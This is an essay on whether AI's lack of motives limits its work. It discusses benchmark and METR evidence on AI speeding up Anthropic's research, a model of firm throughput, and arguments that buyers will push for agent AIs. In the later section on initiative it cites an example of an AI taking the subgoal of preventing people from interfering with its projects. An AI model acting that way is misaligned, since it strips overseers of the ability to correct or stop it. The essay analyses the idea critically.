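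Stronger models still have trouble judging what is important. thezvi quotes a biology trial from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. Participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days. But the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and was poor at judging which technical details mattered most. A lack of motives doesn't explain this, because wanting to find something important doesn't help a researcher recognise it.

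Even with perfect judgement, an AI with no preferences couldn't decide by itself whose benefit should count for more. Suppose a town can afford either a library or a clinic. The AI could predict how many people would use each and how much good it would do them, but someone must decide how to weigh the readers against the patients. This limit does follow from a lack of desire, but it matters only if nobody else makes the decision. The town can hold a vote and then ask the AI to design the building that wins.

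### Maintaining a system for years

Software needs repeated maintenance, and a timer or an alert can start an AI on the work each time. People already use Claude for some of this work. In Anthropic's study, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% over seven months. A person started each of these sessions, but a failure alarm could have started many of them.

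Cantrill later raised a more serious worry, that models pile up code because they have no reason to save effort. The consequences could be severe over several years, and the agent won't be the one called at night when the billing system fails.

A system with no motives may still be able to simplify code when someone asks. A firm can reject changes above a certain size, or schedule an agent once a month just to remove code nobody uses. People still have to think of such rules and decide how much complexity to accept, as the Scion engineers did when they stopped Claude from over-designing.

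No agent of the current kind is yet known to have maintained a large system for years. In ChainSWE, agents did worse when they had to build on their own earlier changes, which suggests that errors may accumulate. That would limit the model even if it had a strong motive to continue.

### Answering for failures

When a bridge cracks, the engineer responsible may have to explain what went wrong, repair the damage and accept a penalty such as a fine or the loss of her licence. An AI agent can help with the explanation and the repair. But a penalty deters only someone who would rather avoid it, so it can't deter a system with no preferences. This limit follows more directly from a lack of motives than any of the other limits does.

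If punishment can't deter a model, that still doesn't limit what it can build. A firm can answer for its AI's work, as it already does for its junior engineers' work, even though a firm has no feelings either. Developers can also partly replace deterrence by retraining a model after a failure to try to change how every copy behaves.

However, if someone must answer for everything a firm releases, the firm can safely release only as much as its people can take responsibility for. A careful engineer won't take responsibility for a design unless she has checked it or had it checked by a method she trusts.

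### A firm whose agents build whatever it specifies

Imagine a software firm with ten engineers who each work 40 hours a week. A typical feature takes them 10 hours to specify, 20 to build and 10 to review, so the firm finishes ten features a week. It then buys agents that can build whatever it specifies and need no human time while they work. The table shows how the firm's output changes as it adds improvements one after another.

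| Change | Hours specifying | Hours building | Hours reviewing | Features per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers do everything | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Agents do the building | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| The agents become ten times faster | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Automatic tests halve the review | 10 | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| One 20-hour brief covers ten related features | 2 | 0 | 5 | 57 |

(The hours are human hours per feature.)

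Faster agents don't help, because the engineers already spend all their time specifying and reviewing. The cap at twice the firm's old output depends on how much the agents can work out from a short brief and how much checking the firm can leave to its tests. The agents' lack of motives doesn't set that cap, since output nearly triples again in the last two rows with no change in their motives. It explains only why the work would stop if the engineers stopped asking for anything.

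In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed the work. In a note published by METR (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa considers how much more research this increase might allow if coding used to take half of a researcher's time.

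If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of human thought, as in the imaginary firm's second row, people who stop coding altogether can at most double their output. An eightfold rise would then be impossible, unless much of the extra code needed less thought or was worth less than the old code. Kwa also considers a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which more code can partly make up for less thought. A team might, for instance, build three designs and compare them instead of arguing about which is best. The formula is

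U = M^β

where U is the gain in research output, M is the gain in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

That is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One comment on his note describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as it used to. In a METR survey from May 2026, the median estimate was that AI tools had made respondents three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026).

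### AI research at Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also estimated how much AI had sped up a whole company. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' progress in one.

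The figure of 1.9 measures how much faster the models improved, whatever the reason. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's tentative estimate as about 80%. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

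All these numbers are uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3-fold or threefold. Lorica adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The benchmarks are mostly tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

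People still directed the research. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people, not by contributing fully autonomously, though METR saw some signs that this would change soon. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish understands METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

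The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. In the imaginary firm, for example, if an engineer produces code 12 times as fast but still has to wait for a decision about what to try next, the project speeds up much less.

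So even if AI has no motives, it has nearly doubled the pace of a very difficult kind of engineering. Its lack of motives may be one reason people still choose the direction, but poor judgement about what is important would have the same effect. According to thezvi, METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate Anthropic's research. But Mowshowitz warns there, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without people less than a year away.

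### Why buyers may want AI that acts unasked

A firm whose staff have no time left to specify and review work will pay for AI that needs less of both. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a general version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, long before today's coding agents. A tool AI only supplies information, and people approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts for itself and learns from the results. Gwern argues that tool AIs will be less efficient and less valuable because people slow them down, and that they will be less intelligent. The claim about intelligence depends on the idea that every problem involves choosing actions. Even a system that only makes predictions, for example, may do better if it can choose which data to learn from.

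Anthropic's experience fits the economic part of the argument. The company reports that its engineers' code output was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of suggesting it for engineers to copy and paste. Output climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The models also became better at programming during this period, so their greater independence may not explain all of the increase.

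Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, sees another source of pressure in the usefulness of subgoals. A system that can set its own subgoals can work backwards from its goal and split a hard problem into easier ones, so Herd expects developers to add this ability to any kind of AI that lacks it. He made this argument shortly after AutoGPT had disappointed its users, and he thought one quick public failure was a poor reason to expect later agents to fail too. The thousands of subtasks in the November Fermat run show that he was right about later agents.

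Buyers don't want initiative in every product. Spreadsheets do nothing until someone opens them, and they have sold well for decades. Trading firms let software buy and sell without asking, but keep tight limits on what it may do. Initiative is much more useful in a large computer system, because the owner often doesn't know that something is wrong, while a spreadsheet's owner knows what she wants from it each time. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that AI companies are trying to supply initiative because their users want it.

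These pressures favour AI that can work out how to reach a goal, but they less clearly favour AI that chooses the goal. A firm gains if an agent repairs its billing system overnight, but not if the agent abandons the repair for a project of its own choosing. Herd's example of a subgoal is preventing people from interfering with the AI's projects, which few owners would pay for. Owners therefore have good reason to keep choosing the goals themselves, even if AI becomes able to do so.

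They may not keep all of it. Shareholders already let a chief executive choose a company's products, because they mainly want profit and she knows the market better than they do. If an AI chose better than she did, they would have the same reason to let it choose, and they might have little alternative if competitors did so first. They would probably still insist on the profit and on the right to dismiss whoever was in charge. Mollick's experiment was a small version of this. He let Fable choose the business, kept the aim of making money, and stopped the project when he no longer liked where it was going.
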